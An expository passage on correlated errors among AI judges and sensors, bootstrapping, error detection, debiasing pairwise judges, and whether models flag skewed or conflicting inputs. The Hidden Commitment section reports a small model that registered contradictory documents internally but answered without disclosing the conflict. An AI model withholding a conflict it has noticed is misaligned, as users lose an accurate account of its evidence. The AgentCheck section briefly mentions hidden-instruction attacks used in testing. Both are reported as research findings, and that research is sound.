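Instead of only allowing for a bias, a system can try to estimate it while it operates. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain how to do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method that updates an estimate as each new reading arrives. The engineer adds the bias to the list of unknowns and gives the filter two equations:

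- reading = true value + bias + random error
- bias now = bias a moment ago + a small random change

After each reading, the filter updates its estimates of the true value and the bias. The small random change lets the bias drift, for example as a sensor warms up.

This works only if the bias is observable. Li defines a quantity as observable if one can infer it, even indirectly or imprecisely, from the available measurements. A car's speed is observable if the car has an inaccurate speedometer, but not if it has no motion sensor.

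A single sensor measuring an unknown quantity gives only the sum of the true value and the bias. A reading of 76 could come from a true value of 76 with no bias or a true value of 70 with a bias of 6, and more readings won't show which. The filter will still estimate the bias, but the estimate depends on its starting assumptions. If it starts with a variance of 100 for the true value and 9 for the bias, an unexpectedly high reading makes it raise the two estimates by amounts in the ratio 100 to 9.

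A second sensor with no bias makes it possible to estimate the first one's bias. Suppose sensor A has an unknown bias and a random error with a standard deviation of 1, while sensor B has no bias but a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between two simultaneous readings is A's bias plus random error with a variance of 1² + 2² = 5. Averaging the difference over 20 pairs gives the bias to within about √(5 / 20) = 0.5. A's corrected readings then have a typical error of about 1.1, well below the error of 2 in the sensor used to correct them. But if B has an undetected bias and reads 3 units too low, the estimate of A's bias will be 3 units too high.

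If two sensors are each biased, comparing their readings shows only the difference between their biases. A bias they share, such as a bonus that every AI grader gives to long essays, cancels out of the comparison.

A change with a known effect can also reveal part of a bias. A parked car isn't turning, so any turning rate its gyroscope shows is error. Similarly, the teacher could have the graders mark a short essay, then mark it again with added repetition that shouldn't affect the score under the rubric. The difference estimates the length bonus without a reference score, but it can't reveal a bias that affects both versions equally.

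### How often language models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may not be independent sources, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public collections of multiple-choice answers. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

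Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, on Hugging Face, shared architectures and similar sizes. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of that trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of a better model's apparent errors.

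These agreement rates also leave out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which a user needs to know to judge how far to trust a vote among models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli marked each model right or wrong on every item and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of two models. The nine judges were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

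The accuracy figures fit the formula fairly well, although it describes averages rather than majority votes. The judges averaged 67.5% accuracy. Three independent judges that good would reach about 75% by majority vote, but the panel of nine reached 72.0%. In Kohli's simulation of nine judges with the same error patterns but independent votes, accuracy was about 94%.

All nine agreed on 319 items, and their answer was right on only 90.9% of those. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel also did little or nothing to improve on its best member:

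| Task | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relation between two sentences, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two AI answers | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Ambiguous items explain only a little of the correlation between the models' errors. The human reference is doubtful when people disagree. If 52 people choose one label and 48 another, nine models that choose the second all count as wrong. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

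Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation was only 0.047 higher for two models from the same family than for two from different families, and the highest, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

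The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about 10 points higher than the average one, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best. The paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help holds only in comparison with the best models. The questions had four options each, so if 15 models had guessed independently at random, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The paper therefore makes too much of finding that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, from which it infers that the group "knows" the answer.

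Some of the shared failures had an obvious cause. Two of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, so adding a sixteenth model would not have supplied the missing document.

Shared errors also matter when different organisations rely on different models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. The 20% figure doesn't measure error, since 20 good recruiters would also agree to reject unsuitable people, but an applicant whom one model underrates will often do badly with the others.

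### When the outcome inflates the correlation

The way forecast errors are measured can make them highly correlated even when the forecasters share no bias. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 yes/no questions whose answers were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, averaging 0.77. Spiro concludes that the models amount to a "single oracle with noise".

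The trouble is that both errors contain the same outcome. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the forecasts and *o* is the outcome, then

Cov(*p*₁ − *o*, *p*₂ − *o*) = Cov(*p*₁, *p*₂) − Cov(*p*₁, *o*) − Cov(*p*₂, *o*) + Var(*o*)

The last term is the same for every forecaster, and it is as large as 0.25 when half the events happen. Suppose two forecasters know nothing, and their forecasts scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first three terms are zero, and each forecaster's error has a variance of 0.25 + 0.01. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.26 = 0.96, even though their forecasts are independent. Two forecasters who always state the true probability would have a correlation of 1. So a correlation of 0.77 is not evidence of a shared bias.

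Spiro repeated the analysis without questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, and the average error correlation was 0.78. Removing those questions doesn't address the problem, because the outcome is still part of both models' errors. The comparison with human forecasters, for whom Spiro cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, doesn't address it either. A fair comparison would need people's forecasts on the same questions, with errors defined in the same way.

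The published figures even allow a check on the "single oracle" reading. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts:

Var(*p*₁ − *p*₂) = Var(*e*₁) + Var(*e*₂) − 2*r* × √(Var(*e*₁) × Var(*e*₂))

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the errors and *r* is their correlation. Each error variance is the model's Brier score minus the square of its average error. For GPT-4o and Claude, the formula gives a variance of 0.169 + 0.156 − 2 × 0.822 × 0.162 = 0.058, or a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The standard deviation is 29 points for the other two pairs, and all three pairs disagree a lot for models that are treated as a single oracle.

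Averaging the three forecasts would also have helped. The same figures imply a Brier score of about 0.150 for the average, compared with 0.161 for Claude, the best of the three, and 0.183 for GPT-4o.

The models' average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. With 568 questions, chance would typically produce an average error of only about 2 points. The correlation doesn't capture this bias because it measures deviations from each model's own average.

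To find out whether the models also share biases that depend on the question, an analyst could sort the questions into classes, such as topics, and split each class at random into two halves. The analyst would then average one model's errors on the first half of each class and another model's errors on the second half, and correlate the two sets of averages across classes. No outcome would affect both averages for a class, so independent random errors would give a correlation near zero. If both models tended to overrate the same topics, the correlation would be positive.

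This takes far more data. Spiro's questions fall into seven topics, which leaves an average of about 40 questions for each half of a topic. Chance alone would then move each average error by 6 or 7 points, enough to hide most differences between topics.

A simpler alternative is to correlate the forecasts separately among questions that resolved yes and among those that resolved no. This also gives a correlation of zero for the two ignorant forecasters. But the correlation includes shared knowledge as well as shared bias, because two well-informed models will both give higher probabilities to the more likely events.

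### Choosing what to combine

Adding a source of a different kind usually helps most. Suppose a panel resembles Kohli's, with nine judges whose errors have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.391. Their average has an error variance of 0.46. A tenth judge of the same kind would lower it only to 0.45. An equally accurate independent source would lower it to 0.31, and even an independent source with twice the error variance would lower it to 0.37.

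A source is different in this sense if its errors have different causes. The fact that a model comes from another company is weak evidence of that. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts agree largely because the pieces of evidence they use are correlated. The text of the missing resolution would have been a different source for the Colombian questions. A different source could be a program that computes the answer for a calculation, or a trained human rater for an essay. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators provide about twice as many effective votes as the AI panels, though the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

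If no such source is available, a user with enough reference values can weight the existing ones by their measured variances and correlations. For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best weight for the second is

(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the first source has an error variance of 1, the second source's typical error is 1.5 times the first's, and their errors have a correlation of 0.39. A simple average has an error variance of 1.11, which is worse than using the first source alone. The best weights are 80% on the first source and 20% on the second, which lower the variance to 0.92.

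This method becomes fragile when the correlation is high. At a correlation of 0.9, the best weight for the second source is −64%, because its reading is used mostly to cancel the error they share. The error variance is then 0.78, but if the real correlation is 0.7, the same weights give 1.40, which is much worse than using the first source alone. Nine sources have 36 correlations to estimate, and all of them can change with the mix of cases. When Kohli tried weights based on the correlations, they closed a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one task and did worse than a simple majority on another.

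The remaining option is to use the best single source, which beat the panel in three of Kohli's four tests and also beat the vote on Colombian law. Choosing it requires a record of how each source did on the same kind of question. Of the nine judges, Qwen3-32B was the best on the first set of sentence pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. Without such a record, a vote is safer than a model chosen at random.

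A user who relies on one model can still use the others to decide what to check. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. Checking all 681 disputed items would have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 were on items where all nine judges gave the same wrong answer.

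## What can be learned about errors without reference answers

Kohli could count the 29 items on which all nine judges made the same mistake only because 100 people had labelled every item. Often there are no such labels, and a user has only the instrument's readings to judge it by. Some tests of those readings can expose errors, but an instrument will pass others however wrong its readings are, so passing those is no evidence that it is accurate.

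### Bootstrapping

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who has no idea whether her fuel gauge is reliable. Every day she looks at it and reasons as follows:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge was right today.

After many days she has a long list of successes and no failures, and she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

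Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has learned that her gauge is reliable, but it is hard to say where she goes wrong. Vogel used the story to argue against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge happens to be reliable, so reliabilism counts step 2 as justified, and step 3 follows from the first two. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, argues that the problem affects every theory that lets people trust a source before they have any reason to think it reliable. In his version, someone tests their colour vision by looking at coloured cards. When a card looks red, they conclude that it is red and that their colour vision worked. The test would go just as well if red things always looked green to them.

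In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum recounts James Van Cleve's argument that any theory ruling out bootstrapping is open to scepticism, which would be a reason to tolerate bootstrapping. Cohen finds bootstrapping hard to accept, because the person with the cards knows before the test starts that every card will count as a success.

Vogel himself rejects the last step because he thinks nobody can use a rule to establish that rule's own reliability. Cohen asks why someone may then use the rule to establish its own perfect record. He also imagines an oracle who announces that colour vision is reliable if it works several times in a row. The last step would then be a deduction instead of an induction, but the reasoning would be no less absurd.

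Jonathan Weisberg proposes that a conclusion reached through intermediate steps is justified only if the original evidence supports it directly. "The card looks red" is no evidence that anyone's colour vision is reliable, so his rule forbids inferring reliability from it. Cohen objects that this rule would let someone know that a card looks red and is red without knowing that its apparent colour matches its real one. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, consider Weisberg's ban too sweeping and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough.

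Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, argues that the problem is in step 2. On his view, Roxanne can't justifiably believe even the first reading without some prior reason to think the gauge reliable. The difficulty with this view is that people seem to need their senses to find out that their senses are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* concludes that no solution seems completely satisfactory. But the difficulty is much smaller for a fuel gauge or an AI model than for eyesight, since people have other ways to check a gauge or a model.

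Titelbaum's diagnosis is the most useful in practice, because it doesn't depend on which step is wrong. He calls Roxanne's procedure a "no-lose investigation". She knows in advance that it can't produce evidence against the gauge, so its result shouldn't count as evidence for the gauge. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man, and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king can't learn the answer from the stories, even if they are all true.

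Roxanne will record a success every day whether or not the gauge works, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand readings don't change the odds that the gauge works. Suppose she compares the gauge with a dipstick instead. If a working gauge matches the dipstick 95% of the time and a broken one 25% of the time, each match multiplies the odds that the gauge works by 3.8, and three independent matches multiply them by about 55. The dipstick can be imperfect, but its errors must not be correlated with the gauge's.

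Roxanne can also test the gauge without a dipstick. If it still reads "full" after she drives 500 km without refilling, it is broken. Cohen grants that someone who never sees colours change for no apparent reason gains a little evidence that their colour vision works. The bootstrapping objection doesn't apply to such tests because an instrument can fail them, but passing a test is evidence only against faults that would have caused a failure.

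### What repeated sampling catches

Asking an AI model the same question several times can expose errors, but not reliably. Unless its temperature is zero, a model picks its words partly at random, so its answer may change when no single answer is much more likely than the others. If it gives a particular wrong answer 70% of the time, the chance that it gives that answer in all of 15 attempts is 0.7¹⁵, or 0.5%, so repetition will almost certainly expose the error. If it gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, the chance is 86%, and repetition will usually miss the error.

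In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call the second kind self-consistent errors. They sampled one answer from a model at temperature 0 and 15 more at 0.5, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Asking the same question repeatedly therefore caught a smaller share of the larger models' errors. All nine models are now old, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

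The researchers then tested four ways to detect errors. The first uses the probability of the words in the answer, and the second asks the model whether its answer is true. The third measures how much the meaning varies across ten answers to the same question. The fourth is a probe, a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong to recognise errors from the model's internal state. The table shows how often each method rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. A method that guessed at random would score 50%.

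| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the words | 75% | 56% |
| Asking the model | 79% | 66% |
| Variation in meaning | 88% | 46% |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 89% | 75% |
| The same, plus a probe of a second model | 92% | 83% |

Self-consistent errors by definition don't vary, so measuring variation in meaning was bound to fail on them. The drop in the other methods' performance is more informative, because it suggests that a model's repeated errors resemble its right answers in other ways too, even in its internal state.

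The last row shows Tan and colleagues' remedy, the cross-model probe. A second model processes the question and the first model's answer, a second probe learns to detect errors from that model's internal state, and the method takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The idea came from the finding that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

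Some of the benefit comes from using a better model. For one set of answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of that model scored 82.5%, a probe of Llama 3.1 70B scored 87.4%, and the two together scored 87.9%. But adding a weaker model can help too. A much smaller second model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 81.3% alone but raised the combined score to 84.5%. The method needs marked answers for training and access to the models' internal states, so most users of commercial models can't use it.

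### How often a unanimous model is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, all long since superseded. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the answers, each asking every assigned question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

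Agreement among the 50 answers correlated with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so high agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was right. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, reaching 80% agreement on 62% of the questions, but only 36% of those answers were wrong.

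The participants didn't record which snapshot of each model they used, and they wrote their own prompts. In a smaller test with recorded snapshots, Ding again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. A few answers in the key look doubtful, so some right answers may have been counted as confident errors.

Changing an irrelevant detail of a question can reveal errors that repeating the question misses. Ding put the options for 48 science questions in two other random orders. The content of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same across the orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. An answer that changes with the order must be wrong in at least one order, so this test can detect errors without an answer key. It won't detect errors caused by a misconception, because the model will choose the same wrong option wherever it appears.

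Asking a second company's model didn't reliably expose the errors either. Ding gave 46 of the questions to three Claude models, ten times each. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions. Their general preferences among wrong options would have produced about five matches. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12, which could be chance. These samples are tiny, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

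This overlap is much larger than the one Tan and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. Ding counts only questions that both models got wrong, and each question has just three wrong options. Tan and colleagues count all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly, and their questions are not multiple-choice.

Agreement among answers is still a good guide to when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulations, stopping once the answers agreed cut the number of samples from 50 to about 20, with no change in the error rate.

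### Contradictions as proof of error

Another test is to ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. Exactly one of "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) extends this test to two AI judges. The most dangerous errors in that setting are false claims that both judges accept, because there is no disagreement to reveal the mistake.

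Suppose the judges accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent judges would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independent judges would both accept 0.5% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, they would both accept about 2.5%, so the weaker judge would miss about half of the better judge's mistakes. The share that both accept can't exceed 5%, the better judge's error rate.

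The formula needs the error rates, and measuring those takes reference answers. Without reference answers, contradictions still give a minimum number of shared errors. Suppose two judges assess 100 pairs of opposite claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim, so these shared errors are visible without knowing which claims are true. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, which looks the same as both judges being right.

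Further analysis of the same answers cannot find those 4. If two judges accept the claim that a drug raises blood pressure and reject the claim that it doesn't, they could both be right or both be wrong, and their answers would be the same. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the answers alone can only place the shared error rate between the rate of double contradictions and the rate at which both judges accept a common claim. If both judges accept a common claim on 90 of the 100 pairs, the shared error rate could be anything from 6% to 90%. Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement, such as the regression correction with three AI labellers, narrow this range only by adding assumptions about how errors coincide.

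Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using both their written answers and probes of their internal states. On four sets of claims, double contradictions revealed 71% to 98% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes, which leads a model to accept both claims. When the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" to remove this tendency, the range fell to 30% to 78%. For the probes, it was 5% to 77%.

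A judge trained to be consistent would seldom contradict itself, so the test would find almost no errors, however many remained. A developer who uses contradictions to train a model therefore can't then use their absence to show that the model is accurate. The test also works only if exactly one claim in each pair is true. If both are true, two accurate judges will accept both, and the test will wrongly count this as a shared error.

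### Looking for the hidden errors

Contradictions between two models can't reveal the false claims on which both agree, so Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find these shared errors from the models' internal states. On the kind of claims it was trained on, the detector scored a shared error as more suspicious than a true claim 82% of the time. On sets of claims it hadn't seen, the figure fell to about 64%. Results varied widely between sets, and the detector did worse than chance in 67 of 428 tests on unseen sets.

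A simpler score uses only the labels that trained the probes and needs no examples of shared errors. It ranks claims by how close the less certain of the two probes was to rejecting them. With probes trained on the same kind of claims, it ranked the shared error first 71% or 77% of the time, depending on the type of probe. That is better than a detector trained on other kinds of claims, but the comparison favours the score because its probes were trained on similar claims.

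The detector worked just as well with the internal state of the better single model as with those of both models. A more accurate probe, trained only to tell true claims from false ones, reached 90%. As with the large second model in Tan and colleagues' study, the gain came mainly from using a better model or probe.

Choosing judges from different model families helped little. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both judges accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, although the correlation was again lower across families. This is partly because two of the families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, the share for the second type of probe was 8.4% both within and across families. For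 the first type, it was still about one percentage point lower across families, but that advantage was no longer clear among models of similar size.

The formula explains why the gain is so small. Two judges that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 9.8% of them if the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each judge's error rate falls to 15%, both will accept 6.8%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a user learns far more from measuring a specific pair on a sample with reference answers than from checking which companies made the models.

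### When merit and bias look the same

People often ask an AI judge which of two answers is better. A judge that always picks the longer answer can pass all the tests described so far, because it picks the same answer in either order and its choices never contradict each other.

It is tempting to estimate this bias from a large number of comparisons and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this is impossible with ordinary comparisons. They use a standard model of pairwise choices, in which the log odds that the judge prefers answer A to answer B are

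(quality of A − quality of B) + *c* × (*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *k*

Here *x* is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, *c* is the judge's bias towards elaboration, and *k* is its bias towards the answer shown first.

Suppose an elaborate answer has a quality of 1, a terse one has a quality of 2, and the judge's bias *c* toward elaborate answers is 2. Ignoring order, the log odds are 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the judge prefers the elaborate answer 73% of the time. If the elaborate answer had a quality of 3 and the judge had no bias, the log odds would also be 3 − 2 = 1. Adding 2 to the quality of every elaborate answer and setting *c* to zero leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so we cannot distinguish a biased judge from an unbiased one whose elaborate answers really are better, however many comparisons we collect. In 48 sets of real judgments, Xu and colleagues found that every value of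 *c* they tried fitted the data equally well. Having 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

Order bias is different, because the user can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge's preference changes, the quality of the answers can't be the reason.

Statistical software will still report a value for *c* if the analyst supplies a prior, which is an assumption about likely values. The usual prior treats quality as unrelated to elaboration, so the software attributes any correlation between apparent quality and elaboration to bias. The correction's accuracy depends on that assumption. Xu and colleagues first tested the correction on answers they had arranged to satisfy the assumption. The task was to find the five best answers in each set of 30. With the correction, Llama 3.1 8B found 82% of them instead of 50%, and four other cheap judges improved by 20 to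 27 percentage points. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five without the correction.

In a collection of machine-written summaries, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. People tended to rate longer summaries higher, so the correction removed score differences that reflected real merit. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and elaboration reached between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Users can't measure that correlation without reference answers.

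### Showing the same content in two forms

We can separate a judge's biases from the quality of the answers by writing each answer in two versions, one terse and one elaborate, and including both in the comparisons. The two versions have the same quality, so only the biases affect the judge's choice between them. Suppose a judge prefers the elaborate version 88% of the time when it comes first and 69% when it comes second. The log odds are 2.0 and 0.8. Their average, 1.4, is the bias towards elaboration, and half their difference, 0.6, is the bias towards the first answer.

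The user can then correct other comparisons. If the judge prefers an elaborate answer to a different, terse one 75% of the time after allowing for order, the log odds are 1.1. Subtracting the bias of 1.4 leaves −0.3, so an unbiased judge would choose the elaborate answer only 43% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested this design with four open-weight judges. They moved *c* by up to one point either way from its best estimate and measured how much this changed the log-likelihood, which shows how well each value fits the data. A difference of 3 means that one value makes the data about 20 times as probable as another. With ordinary comparisons, the difference was zero. With paired versions, it was 10.8 for 8 pieces of content and 172.7 for 40.

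The method assumes that elaboration adds nothing of value. Xu and colleagues used authoritative-sounding clauses with no content, but a real explanation might improve an answer, and the calculation would count that improvement as bias. Someone has to decide what counts as the same content, so the design replaces reference scores with a different human judgment. It also estimates a single bias for all answers. If the judge rewards elaboration more in weak answers than in strong ones, the user has to compare the paired versions separately for weak and strong answers.

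If rewriting the answers isn't practical, a few trusted comparisons can show whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues proposed applying it only if the corrected ranking agreed with the trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected ranking did. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 60 sets of answers, though its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. It applied a helpful correction only 34% of the time with ten trusted comparisons and 59% with 40.

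## Whether a model can flag that its inputs are skewed

Repeating or reversing a question can expose faults in a model's answers, but it doesn't test the evidence behind them. A user could ask the model to examine that evidence and raise a flag, which is a warning that an input is skewed or the answer is unreliable. An input is skewed if the way it was selected, copied or recorded, or what it leaves out, makes it misrepresent its subject.

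### What a flag requires

Whether an input is evidence of skew depends on how it could have come about:

odds of skew after reading = odds before × (chance of this input from a skewed process) / (chance of this input from a fair process)

Suppose a company sends a model five trials of its drug, all favourable, and that one company in ten sends only favourable trials while the rest choose five at random. If 70% of trials in the field come out favourable, independently of one another, a company choosing at random would send five favourable ones 0.7⁵ = 17% of the time, and a selective company always would. This result is 5.9 times as likely from a selective company, so the chance that this company selected its trials rises from 10% to 40%.

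A more careful company could include one or two unfavourable trials, so that its sets have the same mix as fair ones. The ratio would then be 1, and the chance of selection would stay at 10% however good the model was and however closely it read the trials.

The model also needs an accurate estimate of how often trials come out favourable when no one has selected the evidence. With a mistaken estimate of 95%, it would calculate a ratio of 1.3 and raise the probability of selection to only 13%.

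Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, prove a similar result about questions. Suppose someone asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't. The question has the same wording either way, so a model that responds to the wording alone can't do both. This assumes that the model would be the same whether or not the study exists, but in practice a model may have read about a real study in training. It could also search for the study, and for that case Mason and Anand prove only that training can't teach the right behaviour if the supervisor doesn't have the resources to check the answers.

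Three situations call for different remedies:

- The skew is visible in the input, such as a 2011 date on a "current" figure, a missing step in an argument or two documents that contradict each other.
- The skew is visible only to someone with outside knowledge, such as a false date for a well-known event.
- The model's training data share the skew, so the false input agrees with what the model has learned.

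### Old dates and contradictions

Skew should be easiest to catch when it is visible in the input itself. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested this on agents, which are models that call tools such as databases. They recorded each agent's run with its tools working, then replayed it with one tool response altered. The 120 scenarios covered 12 kinds of fault, and the five set-ups were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and two versions of an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four kinds of fault were attacks, such as hidden instructions. The table shows the other eight, each tested with ten scenarios on every set-up.

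| Fault | Passes out of 50 |
| --- | --- |
| Tool timed out | 43 |
| Tool reported an error | 47 |
| Tool denied permission | 44 |
| Tool changed its data format | 50 |
| Out-of-date value | 25 |
| Two tools contradicted each other | 26 |
| Response to a different question | 23 |
| Empty result without an error | 21 |

The agents handled 92% of the open failures properly, but only 48% of the silent ones in the last four rows. To handle a silent failure properly, an agent had to point out the old date or the conflict, notice that the response was off topic, or treat an empty result as missing data instead of a "no".

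In one scenario, the user asked for India's most recent population figure, and the tool returned 1.21 billion, labelled 2011. Llama and both Gemini set-ups presented it as current. DeepSeek warned that it was old and added a 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion, while GPT-4.1 mini gave the 2024 figure.

Standard repairs didn't help with stale data. Automatic retries raised Llama's passes on timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but it passed only 3 or 4 of the ten stale-data scenarios, whichever repair was used. A stale response doesn't look like a failure, so nothing triggers a retry. Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps and comparing the results of different calls. Ordinary software can do both without relying on the model.

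Mazumder and Lia wrote the silent-fault scenarios themselves and call their findings a hypothesis. Most of the models are old. DeepSeek, the strongest, passed 29 of the 40 silent-fault tests. The pass counts cover only the faulty runs, so they leave out false alarms. An agent that doubted every figure would pass most of these tests, but its warnings would be useless.

A model can also register a contradiction without reporting it. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small Qwen model (0.8 billion parameters) pairs of documents that supported incompatible answers. They told it to describe any conflict before answering, but it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict.

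While the model wrote its answer, its internal state showed almost perfectly which document it was following. A different signal, in later layers and before the answer began, indicated whether it would mention the conflict. Assefa and Cho shifted the model's internal state towards disclosure in 109 cases where it had not mentioned the conflict. It then acknowledged the conflict in up to 46 of them, and in the Pokémon case it gave both dates correctly. In at least some cases, therefore, the model had registered the conflict but not reported it. Larger models probably disclose more conflicts, but users still can't assume that the documents agree when a model mentions no conflict.

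### Missing evidence

A gap is harder to flag than a contradiction, because the model has to notice something that isn't there. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to do this with a method called SuffiCE:

1. Take a question and make several versions of its evidence, each with different parts missing.
2. Have a model answer ten times from each version, and record how often it is right.
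3. Ask the model whether it has enough to answer or should seek more information, and take the probability it gives to "answer" as its confidence.
4. Train that confidence to match the success rate from step 2.

Probability calibration alone wouldn't be enough to flag skewed inputs. A model can be calibrated by reporting its average success rate every time, which gives no warning when half the evidence is missing.

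Li and colleagues tested four models, from Qwen3.5-4B to Kimi K2.6, on two sets of medical diagnoses and one set of questions that require three linked facts. Training lowered the Brier score of the models' confidence by 20% to 60%. The score after training was also 5% to 28% lower than the score from simply rescaling the old confidence.

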